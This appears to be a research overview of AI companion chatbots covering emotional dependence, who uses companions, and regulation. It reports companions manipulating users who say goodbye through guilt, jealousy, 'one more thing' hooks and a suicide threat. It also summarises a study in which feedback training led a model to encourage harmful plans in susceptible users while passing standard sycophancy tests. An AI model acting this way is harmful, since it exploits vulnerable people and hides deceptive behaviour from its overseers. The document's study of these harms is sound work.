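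Participants said their companions kept asking follow-up questions. When one man said he felt better, his companion asked him to describe the feeling in more detail. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that Replika consistently asked vulnerable users follow-up questions, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer over four weeks.

A chatbot's memory of past conversations seems to matter less than one might expect. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt that her companion cared about her because it brought up small things she had mentioned long ago. But when Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some chatbots a memory, participants clearly noticed it, yet it made little difference to most outcomes. Friendlier chatbots without any memory also seemed to remember more than colder ones did, so an impression of personal interest may be enough.

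Warmth and agreement are hard to separate. A woman in the interview study turned to her companion more often because it took her side against her boyfriend. In tests on the model from the UK trial, making it as friendly as possible raised its score for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 37% at the coldest setting to 89%. (Both settings were more extreme than those in the trial itself.)

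When a companion expresses needs of its own, the user becomes the one who gives comfort. One student told his companion he was tired of studying, and it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He then asked what was worrying it. De Freitas argues that someone who leaves such a companion gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who appears to need them. If so, these appeals should work best on people who are already attached, but researchers have not yet tested this.

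Some companions also message users first. While one participant was visiting her real-life boyfriend, her companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with a person instead of it. Unlike most app notifications, these sounded jealous.

### When the user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, so the app can respond before they do.

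The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. They judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to the goodbyes manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. The study's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish; the average across all six apps is 31%.

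The definition of manipulation was broad. In the most common type, the companion implied that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without bad intent. Other types were harder to excuse, such as a character grabbing the user's arm.

The researchers then tested whether such replies work. In their experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a farewell. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

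| Reply to the farewell | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Pleading that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Saying it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 |

Curiosity helped explain why participants stayed to hear "one more thing" after saying goodbye to the chatbot, and anger led some to send extra messages. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Among people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Guilt had no measurable role, but participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes.

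In another experiment, the promise of "one more thing" worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. In a final experiment, people saw the replies and said how they would react. Pleading and grabbing made them more inclined to give up the app, but "one more thing", the tactic that had held people longest, did not.

The "One more thing" message added 82 seconds to a conversation, so five goodbyes a day would add only about seven minutes. By comparison, time limits cut use by 22 minutes a day in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment. A user attached to a companion might stay much longer than a new user, or might learn to ignore the message. The experiments didn't test this, because each participant used the chatbot for only one session.

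### Wanting a companion more while liking it less

The UK trial lasted four weeks, long enough to show how attachment changes. Participants, who matched the UK population by age, gender and race, talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. Of the 1,996 who started, 91% reached the final session.

All the chatbots ran on the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, but differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. A language model represents text as lists of numbers. The researchers used thousands of pairs of friendly and impersonal replies to find a pattern in those numbers, called a steering vector, that makes replies friendlier. Adding the vector made the chatbot joke, describe feelings and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. This gave five levels, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking, with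 about 400 people at each. Users find a steering vector harder to override than a written instruction, so they couldn't easily persuade a cold chatbot to act like a friend.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy. The table compares the two relationship-seeking levels with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking chatbots |
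|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | No clear difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Relying on the chatbot (0–100) | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts (0–100) | +2.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool (0–100) | +14.5 |
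| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional and social health after four weeks | No clear difference |

Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking and were lower at the strongest level. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking, and the typical 2025 model was slightly more than halfway from the neutral level to that peak.

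Relationship-seeking chatbots were 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Users' moods improved slightly more after talking to relationship-seeking chatbots, and this benefit also shrank over time. But sadness about conversations ending rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and faster with relationship-seeking chatbots.

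At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. About 44% stayed to say goodbye. Their odds of doing so were twice those of a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, though the researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random. Participants said goodbye to relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots at similar rates overall.

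Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. A smoker may crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it. The trial measured liking by how likeable and engaging participants rated the chatbot, and wanting by how sad they felt about the end of the week's conversations. It then grouped participants by whether each measure rose or fell over the month.

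| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% (growing engagement) | 13.8% (healthy satiation) |
| Liking fell | 23.0% (signs of dependency) | 18.1% (disengagement) |

People in the healthy satiation group enjoyed the chatbot more over time but were less sad to stop. Those with signs of dependency enjoyed it less and were sadder to stop.

For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person showed signs of dependency. The published odds ratio implies rates of about 25% and 21%. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics had a similar effect. Combining the two, which is closer to how people use a companion, led to one extra case for every 11 people, or about 27% compared with 18%. Most people who showed signs of dependency would therefore probably have shown them with a relationship-avoiding chatbot too.

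"Signs of dependency" is a strong label for this measure, because any fall in liking combined with any rise in sadness counted, however small. The researchers measured sadness with a single question, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. People can be sorry to lose a chatbot without being unable to stop using it. The researchers also set the schedule and paid people to keep to it, so the trial measured attachment and couldn't show whether anyone used the chatbot more than they wanted.

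Using a friendlier chatbot for four weeks made people more attached to it but didn't measurably improve or harm their well-being. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but the difference, 0.06 standard deviations, is too small to mean much for one person.

### Trying to quit

Some users try to stop and fail. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 318 posts on a Character.AI forum by users who appeared from their posts to be 13 to 17. In 60 posts, teenagers were frustrated with their own use, often because they couldn't stop. Another common complaint was putting the app ahead of schoolwork, friends or sleep. Fifteen posts described quitting and then coming back, in some cases whenever the writer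 felt low.

Deleting the app didn't always end the attachment. One teenager still thought about the characters every day and felt guilty for abandoning them. In a Drexel news release (republished by Neuroscience News as *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*), Namvarpour said leaving a chatbot "is not just stopping a habit" because it can feel like moving away from something meaningful.

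The posts also describe what helped people quit. Eighteen mentioned new friends, a relationship or other activities, after which the urge to use the app often faded. Seventeen said stricter content filters had made the chatbots dull. If having company makes quitting easier, people with little social support should find it harder, but this is an inference from a few posts.

The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "quit," and teenagers who got bored with Character.AI after a week had little reason to write about it. The numbers therefore don't measure how common such problems are.

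Companions can make it harder for users to leave, but their resistance can also put users off. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. Another left Kindroid but went back because its animated characters seemed so alive. A third tried to break up with a Character.AI character, which replied that it would kill itself if she left. The reply frightened her so much that she became wary of having another AI relationship.

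### Heavy use, loneliness and relief

In the best-known trial of chatbot use and loneliness, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

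People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so these results don't show that longer use caused the problems. Someone having a lonely month may talk to ChatGPT more. Participants averaged only about 5 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, far below the hours some companion users report.

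For the same amount of use, participants randomly assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to type, but these advantages disappeared with heavy use. Assigned personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than freely chosen ones. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it was the reason.

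Guingrich and Graziano ran a 21-day trial with 183 people, which De Freitas summarizes. Daily chats with a companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with word games, and four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is some evidence against the idea that companions are inherently addictive, though participants assigned to a chatbot may never have formed the attachment that makes quitting hard.

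Several studies have found that AI companions can relieve loneliness. In experiments by De Freitas and others, talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger and more than watching YouTube. Loneliness fell again each day for a week, but the benefit didn't build up. A six-week trial found that college students with a wellness companion felt less lonely than those without it. In another trial, however, texting a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had briefly met beforehand. In a survey of 1,006 student Replika users, about 3% said, without being asked about it directly, that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

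Studies of people who already use companions are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them about a year later. Continued use predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. But 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether. The survey doesn't show how easily they stopped. People who had lost interest may also have been less likely to answer the follow-up, so the true share who stopped could be higher.

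Chat records also suggest that heavy reliance on a companion is not the same as harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 non-role-play conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. It found behavior linked to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking reassurance, in 63% of the conversations and visible signs of harm in 10.5%. The second figure could be too low, because harm to someone's sleep or friendships may not appear in a chat.

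Together, these results are consistent with many users getting short-term relief and a smaller group having lasting problems. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots encourage extreme dependence, also describes a subgroup of users whose dependence grows.

### How training can single out susceptible users

A company's chatbot could end up treating susceptible people worse even if nobody planned it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how in a simulation. The researchers trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users, played by another language model. Some of these users said they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most of them rated balanced advice highly, but susceptible ones preferred encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they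 were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the others sensible advice. A model can win more approval by treating the two groups differently if, for example, 80% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible users approve of sensible advice, while 30% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible users approve of encouragement.

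| Invented example with 98 ordinary users and 2 susceptible ones | Expected approvals |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 79.0 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 31.2 |
| Good advice for ordinary users, encouragement for susceptible ones | 80.2 |

A model earns the most approval by treating susceptible users differently from everyone else. The overall gain is tiny, but training rewards each conversation separately, so the gain with susceptible users is large enough for the model to learn from. A company looking at average ratings would see only a slight improvement, and standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language often failed to detect the problem too.

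The simulation included clear hints about who was susceptible, which made the task easier. Real users also give hints, such as saying they have nobody else to talk to. If lonely people give more approval to a clingy companion, training could leave people without social support with less control over their use than people who have it, even though the model has no information about anyone's income or background. Nobody has shown this in a commercial companion.

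Later work suggests the risk is real but not inevitable. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which also used simulated users, found that prior safety training can either reduce or worsen the resulting harm, depending on how researchers set up the simulation.

Meta had a related problem with real users. Nie and colleagues found that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when chatbots tend to be flattering, so a model that predicted approval learned to score flattering replies higher. They concluded that these signals were unsuitable for training the chatbot directly. Meta still used them as one of several scores for choosing training examples, which reduces the push toward flattery but doesn't eliminate it.

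Even users' honest ratings can mislead companies that collect them too early. Over 20 sessions in the UK trial, relationship-seeking chatbots lost nearly two-thirds of their advantage in engagement. A company that trains its chatbot on reactions to single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like a friendlier chatbot a month later.

### Deliberate design and accidental behavior

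Some of the ways companions hold on to users are clearly deliberate. Notifications and in-app gifts exist only because a company built the systems for them. It is harder to establish why a companion makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye. Knox and colleagues list several possible causes of harmful traits in companions, including commercial incentives, training for engagement, and training data that contains the same behavior. Many novels and films show lovers begging each other to stay, and a model trained on them may do the same without being instructed to.

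Users write many of the characters themselves. The Character.AI companion that threatened suicide was based on a book character with a mental illness. That description may have led to the threat, though the company chose to allow such a reply.

In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, Flourish produced no manipulative farewells, so a company can avoid them. But Chai, whose maker had publicly described training its chatbot to keep people talking, had the lowest rate among the other five apps. Chai may have changed its methods since 2023, or training a chatbot for longer conversations may not make it manipulate users who try to leave. The audit recorded only the replies, so it can't show what any company intended. Establishing intent would require internal documents like those from the Meta and TikTok cases, or tests of the same model with and without the company's instructions.

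## Who uses AI companions and who becomes dependent on them

In the United States, age predicts who uses AI for company much better than education does. Poorer teenagers are about twice as likely as richer ones to use Character.AI, but there is less evidence on whether income predicts use among adults. Among adults who use AI for company, less sociable people are much more attached to it, while attachment varies little with income. But people can be attached to a companion without losing control of their use, and surveys rarely measure whether people use AI more than they want to.

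### How many adults use AI for company

In May 2026, Elon University surveyed 4,031 American adults who use the internet. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) classed 27% of them as companion users.

| Groups compared | Share who count as companion users |
|---|---|
| Ages 18–29, 30–49, 50–64, 65 and over | 36%, 38%, 17%, 14% |
| Men, women | 30%, 24% |
| White, Black, Hispanic, other | 26%, 31%, 32%, 18% |
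| High school or less, some college, four-year degree, postgraduate degree | 24%, 31%, 29%, 25% |

AI companion use is highest among people with a middle level of education and about equally low among the least and most educated, so it does not rise or fall steadily with education. The survey does not break down companion users by income.

The total is high because the definition is broad. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an illustrated summary of the same survey, explains that the survey counted anyone who had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes: entertainment, sharing experiences, personal advice, discussing feelings, company when lonely, role-play or romantic chat. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a funny poem would count. Two-thirds of companion users had used AI for entertainment, but only 20% had used it for company when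 lonely and 9% for romantic chat.

The 20% who used AI when lonely are about 5% of online adults (0.27 × 0.20), close to the 4% of all adults who told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots for companionship. So the surveys roughly agree on similar questions, even though their headline totals differ widely.

| What the survey counted | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Using chatbots for companionship (Pew) | 4% |
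| Using AI when lonely (Elon, online adults) | About 5% |
| Being a frequent user of AI companion apps (Verasight) | 8% |
| Using chatbots for emotional support or advice (Pew) | 10% |
| Any of seven social or entertainment uses (Elon, online adults) | 27% |
| Ever having used an AI companion app (Verasight) | 35% |

The last figure comes from Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026). The question did not define a companion app, and some people may have been thinking of ChatGPT. In Pew's survey, only 3% of adults said they used Character.AI. British totals also depend on how use is defined. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that about a third of adults had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

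The wording of survey questions also affects which groups appear to use AI companions most. In the Elon survey, about 22% of online men and 14% of online women used AI to entertain themselves. This difference accounts for much of the gender gap in companion use. The shares who discussed their feelings with AI were almost equal, at 8% and 9%. Pew found no gender difference in using AI for companionship, and slightly more women than men sought emotional support from it.

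Racial differences in chatbot use are larger for more personal purposes. According to Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026), 2% of White adults use chatbots for companionship, compared with 5% of Black, 7% of Hispanic and 9% of Asian adults. For emotional support, the shares are 7% of White, 15% of Black, 13% of Hispanic and 17% of Asian adults. The Asian figures cover only English speakers. White adults use chatbots overall nearly as often as Black and Hispanic adults, so access doesn't explain why fewer White adults use them for support. Age may explain some of the gap, since White Americans are older on average.

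### Teenagers and the app they choose

Among teenagers, household income is linked to which AI service they use. Faverio and Sidoti (2025) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*. In households with incomes below $75,000, 14% of teenagers used Character.AI, compared with 7% in richer households. ChatGPT use was lower in the poorer households, at 52% compared with 62%.

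| Household income | Any chatbot | ChatGPT | Character.AI | Online almost constantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 56% | 48% | 15% | 54% |
| $30,000–$74,999 | 60% | 53% | 13% | 49% |
| $75,000 or more | 66% | 62% | 7% | 35% |

The difference is even larger among teenagers who use chatbots. Roughly 27% of those in the poorest group use Character.AI (15 / 56), compared with 11% in the richest (7 / 66). The survey ran in September and October 2025, shortly before Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters, so current use is probably lower.

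*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21% of Black teenagers in the same survey had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. Black teenagers were also the most likely to use Character.AI (16%, compared with 10% of Hispanic and 6% of White teenagers). Part of the income difference may therefore reflect race, and vice versa. According to Dataconomy, Faverio told TechCrunch that the racial differences were hard to explain but matched earlier differences in social media use.

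In households earning under $30,000, 30% of parents would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 18% in households earning $75,000 or more. Poorer parents may see a chatbot as a substitute for a therapist they can't afford. They are also less likely to have talked with their teenager about chatbots (43% compared with 56%), so a poorer teenager who becomes too attached to one may be less likely to have discussed the risks at home.

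### Why adults and teenagers look different

The contrast between adults and teenagers partly reflects what the surveys count. The Elon survey counts people by what they use chatbots for, regardless of which chatbot they use, while the teenage income figures count users of particular services. The Character.AI figure therefore leaves out any richer teenager who confides in ChatGPT instead.

Work probably also affects who uses chatbots. Pew found that 41% of lower-income adults use them, compared with 66% of upper-income adults. An office worker who already uses ChatGPT for their job can easily ask it about a breakup, while a cleaner may have had less reason to start using it. Teenagers' access depends less on their jobs, and poorer teenagers spend more time online than richer ones.

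When researchers compare adults by service, the results look more like the pattern among teenagers. The research group Epoch AI pooled three surveys of about 5,000 US adults in total from March and April 2026 and compared the incomes of people who had used each service in the past week.

| Service | Weekly users surveyed | Household income under $50,000 | Household income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
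| Claude | 201 | 6% | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 1,611 | 17% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 359 | 32% | 37% |
| Character.AI | 39 | 47% | 33% |
| All US adults, for comparison | – | 24% | 50% |

Only 39 of the people surveyed used Character.AI, so the estimates for its users are rough. Allowing for the margin of error, 20% to 46% of its adult users have high incomes, compared with 50% of all adults. Its adult users are therefore probably poorer than average, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

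Age could explain this result. In the Elon survey, 10% of companion users under 45 had used Character.AI, compared with 3% of older users, and young adults tend to earn less. Age is a much weaker explanation for the teenage pattern, because a 15-year-old's household income comes mainly from their parents.

The audit of goodbyes by De Freitas and colleagues found that some companions make it harder to leave than others. Poorer teenagers could have more trouble stopping simply because they use those companions more often. None of these surveys tested that explanation.

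### Who becomes attached

Emotional dependence means relying on an AI companion for comfort so heavily that the user is distressed without it or neglects other relationships. In the Elon survey, 38% of companion users overall agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI, which is close to the distress in this definition.

Among people who used AI daily, 58% agreed, compared with 27% of those who used it a few times a week or month and 13% of those who used it a few times a year. The last column below applies these rates to each group's mix of frequent and occasional users to estimate how many people in the group would expect a loss if only frequency of use mattered.

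| Companion users | Use AI daily | Would feel a loss | Expected from frequency of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $50,000 | 28% | 37% | 34% |
| Income $50,000–$100,000 | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Income $100,000 or more | 44% | 34% | 40% |
| Low sociability | 32% | 47% | 36% |
| Moderate sociability | 40% | 37% | 38% |
| High sociability | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Ages 18–44 | 41% | 45% | 39% |
| Ages 45 and over | 26% | 20% | 33% |

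The least sociable people used AI about as often as the most sociable, but were much more likely to expect a loss. They were also more likely to say they would rather talk to AI than to friends or family (23% against 4%). Expected loss differed even more by age. Young adults are more likely to use AI for company, and those who do are more attached than their frequency of use would suggest.

The survey asked about close relationships, days without much social contact and how much people enjoy talking to strangers. Low sociability may therefore reflect a preference for being alone as well as a lack of friends. Attachment to an AI companion could also cause isolation rather than result from it.

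Income is linked to attachment more weakly and less certainly. The poorest group was much less likely than the richest to use AI daily but about as likely to expect a loss. Poorer people may therefore be more attached at the same level of use, which would resemble the gap in harm found for social media. But richer companion users were also about twice as likely to use AI for work or school (52% against 27%), which is unlikely to create much attachment. The poorest group had only about 360 people and the richest about 260, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

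Poorer companion users were more likely to turn to AI because they were lonely. Among those with incomes under $50,000, 24% did so, compared with 20% in the middle income group and 15% of those with $100,000 or more. Black companion users were also more likely to do so than White ones (28% against 17%), but only slightly more likely to expect a loss (37% against 35%). Graduates were slightly more likely to expect a loss than other companion users (40% against 35%).

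None of these answers establishes that some groups have less control over their use than others. About 20% of companion users had asked AI to help them judge whether their use was healthy or dependent, which suggests that some had doubts. The survey did not measure how many had tried and failed to cut down.

### Loneliness, attachment style and distress

In a 2025 survey of more than 1,100 Character.AI users, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. This use was associated with lower well-being, particularly among people who used chatbots intensively and had little human support. Those who most need company may therefore benefit least from chatbots, although some may have turned to them because they were already unhappy.

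Attachment style, meaning how readily people form close bonds and how secure they feel in them, may matter too. In the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, participants with a stronger tendency to become attached to other people ended the month lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more ended up more dependent on it. The researchers didn't assign these traits at random, so something else, such as a recent breakup, may explain the results.

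A British survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17, published in a 2025 report by the online-safety charity Internet Matters, found a similar difference. Among those who used chatbots, 12% said they did so because they had nobody else to talk to. The share was 23% among vulnerable children, a group that included those with special educational needs or a health condition requiring professional help. This suggests that the children with the fewest people to turn to may rely on chatbots most, though vulnerability in this sense isn't the same as poverty.

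The most detailed study of distress, *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), comes from Australia. It followed 102 adults who had used role-play companions before. The researchers built a version of Character.AI, with copies of popular characters running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants chatted with a character for about ten minutes a day for a week and rated their mood with an emoji three times a day. They then spent a week off the platform. They filled in a depression questionnaire at the start, after the first week and at the end.

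An algorithm sorted participants into four groups by their starting levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety. In the largest group, 57 people scored low on all three. Another 12 were mainly anxious, 10 had milder distress, and 23 scored high on all three. The last three groups, the vulnerable participants, made up 44% of the total. The paper's discussion misstates this as nearly 44% of vulnerable users having lower and less stable moods.

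Mood improved during the daily sessions in every group, although the improvement among anxious people could be due to chance. But the anxious group's mood fell between the first and sixth days, while the low-distress group's stayed fairly stable. Depression scores fell during the week of use among people with milder distress and those with high scores on every measure.

After a week without the companion, depression scores rose again in the group with milder distress. This could indicate dependence, but the group had only ten people, and the published statistics conflict. The reported test value of 1.05 normally corresponds to about a 29% probability of seeing a change that large by chance, but the paper gives 4%.

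The study also had no comparison group of non-users, so the high depression scores might have fallen anyway. Distressed participants will have lower average moods almost by definition, because the researchers grouped people by distress.

The three distressed groups averaged about 180 exchanges per person, compared with 162 in the low-distress group. The difference is small, though the researchers' schedule left limited room for people to lose control. One of the 16 users they interviewed separately described something closer to dependence. This person felt comforted while chatting but later felt bad about preferring the character to people.

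### What company figures can show

Companies can look for signs of dependence in far more conversations than researchers can. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

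These percentages are low partly because most people don't use ChatGPT for company. In Pew's survey, 8% of American chatbot users sought companionship. If that share also held for ChatGPT users worldwide, and everyone OpenAI identified as attached belonged to that 8%, the rate among companion users would be about 2% a week (0.15% / 8%). The share over a year would be higher, since different people may show signs of attachment in different weeks.

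Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Claude usage is a weak guide to how other services affect poorer people, because 80% of Claude's weekly US users in Epoch AI's data had household incomes of at least $100,000.

Automatic detection can also miss the people who are worst off. In the Australian study, software flagged 24% of exchanges in the low-distress group for content such as violence or harassment, compared with 6% to 11% in the distressed groups. A cheerful user acting out a sword fight may be flagged more often than a depressed user having a quiet conversation. OpenAI looked for signs of attachment and crisis rather than violent content, but it did not split its estimates by income, education or race.

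### What loneliness implies about income

The surveys of companion use above don't show whether poorer people are more likely to become dependent, but rates of loneliness by income give some indication. In a 2024 survey by Harvard's Making Caring Common project, 29% of Americans earning under $30,000 said they were lonely, compared with 18% of those earning over $100,000.

Suppose 10% of lonely chatbot users and 3% of other users become dependent, whatever their income. These rates are invented. The example combines them with Harvard's figures on loneliness and Pew's on chatbot use, although the two surveys divide income groups differently.

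| | Lower income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people | 29% | 18% |
| Chatbot users who become dependent | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| Adults who use chatbots | 41% | 66% |
| All adults who become dependent | 2.1% | 2.8% |

Loneliness is much more common in the poorer group, but dependence among users differs by less than one percentage point between the two groups. Most people in both groups aren't lonely, and some of them become dependent too. Across all adults, dependence is more common in the richer group because more of its members use chatbots.

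The gap among users would be wider if lonely poor people fared worse than lonely rich people, for example because they have fewer affordable alternatives to a chatbot. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that companionship use was linked to lower well-being among people with little support. This fits the possibility, but they measured support rather than income.

The gap across the whole population could also change as more people gain access. American women caught up with men in overall chatbot use between 2024 and 2026, and poorer adults may catch up with richer ones. If 66% of both groups in the example used chatbots, 3.3% of poorer adults and 2.8% of richer ones would become dependent.

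Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Early users there are probably mostly well-off. If so, researchers will learn little from current surveys about how companions will affect poorer people once access is cheap.

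## Design changes and laws for AI companions

Researchers have directly tested two ways to make companion-style chatbots easier to resist: making them less relationship-seeking and having them accept a user's goodbye. Most laws on AI companions rely instead on notices and reminders, and their stricter rules mainly cover minors. Adults with few social ties, who were especially likely to be attached to AI in the Elon survey, are mostly covered by notices and reminders, which have the weakest evidence.

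### Break reminders

Character.AI announced a break reminder in 2024 for people who had chatted for an hour, and OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, according to Gizmodo. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2026) lists break reminders and "Quiet Hours" among its features but gives no figures on whether teenagers stop chatting when they see them.

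The closest evidence on reminders comes from TikTok, whose default prompt cut use by about a minute and a half a day. Reminders might work better in a chat than in a feed because a chat has natural pauses, or they might work worse because leaving a companion can feel like letting someone down. Having the character itself suggest going to bed might persuade more people, but it could also make the character seem more caring and deepen the attachment.

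This measure depends on users choosing to stop, so it probably helps people who have a reason to stop, such as an early start or a friend to meet, more than people with nothing else planned.

California requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows to be minors, which is late for most people. The survey of 467 adults who talk to AI for social reasons found that they averaged 5.5 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 7.5. If their use follows a lognormal distribution, with many light users and a few very heavy ones, the typical person spends about 28 minutes a day and only about 8% average more than two hours. Teenagers may use companions more, but few of these adults would often reach three hours in one conversation.

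### Notices that the companion isn't human

New York's first companion law requires a notice that the user isn't talking to a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The theory behind such rules is that people will become less attached if they remember that the companion has no feelings.

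Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo disputed this theory in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes. People who seek out a companion already know it is software and become attached anyway. Some confide in it because it isn't human and so won't tease them or tell the whole school. Confiding makes people feel closer, so a notice that the companion isn't human could strengthen the attachment that lawmakers want to weaken.

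Notices could also hurt users. Someone who gets comfort only from a chatbot may feel lonelier when a pop-up points out that nobody is there. The two researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, a notice could add to a suicidal user's wish to join the companion in its own world. WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, reports that the researchers also worry that users may reveal intimate details without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

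Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who surveyed Character.AI users, recommend clear notices on companions that invite personal disclosure. The notices would tell users that the companion is not a person, has no feelings and can't replace human care. In their survey, people who disclosed more when using chatbots for company had lower well-being. If notices do encourage disclosure, that finding counts against them, though it may only reflect that unhappy people have more to disclose.

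The argument against notices is based on studies of how people relate to chatbots, not on a trial of notices, so the harm is only a plausible risk. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that notices may be useful in some contexts and want research on when to send or pause them. A trial could compare a single notice at the start with repeated ones and test whether lonely users react differently.

Some users may be confused about what they are talking to. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of AI for people with cognitive impairment, found that disclosure alone didn't ensure that users understood. A notice reaches everyone without effort, but each person then has to understand it and act on it. Such a notice could do the most harm to the people with the least support.

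### Time limits and delays

A time limit requires little effort from the user if the company turns it on by default and the user can't lift it. The evidence on time limits comes from older products, including phones in Allcott and colleagues' experiment and video games under China's rules.

Character.AI used a limit of two hours a day for minors, and California lawmakers proposed the same figure. Such a limit would affect only the heaviest users. It wouldn't help someone who planned to chat for 20 minutes and stayed for 90. It could also cut someone off in the middle of a painful conversation, though a warning a few minutes beforehand, like the ones in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, might make the cutoff less jarring.

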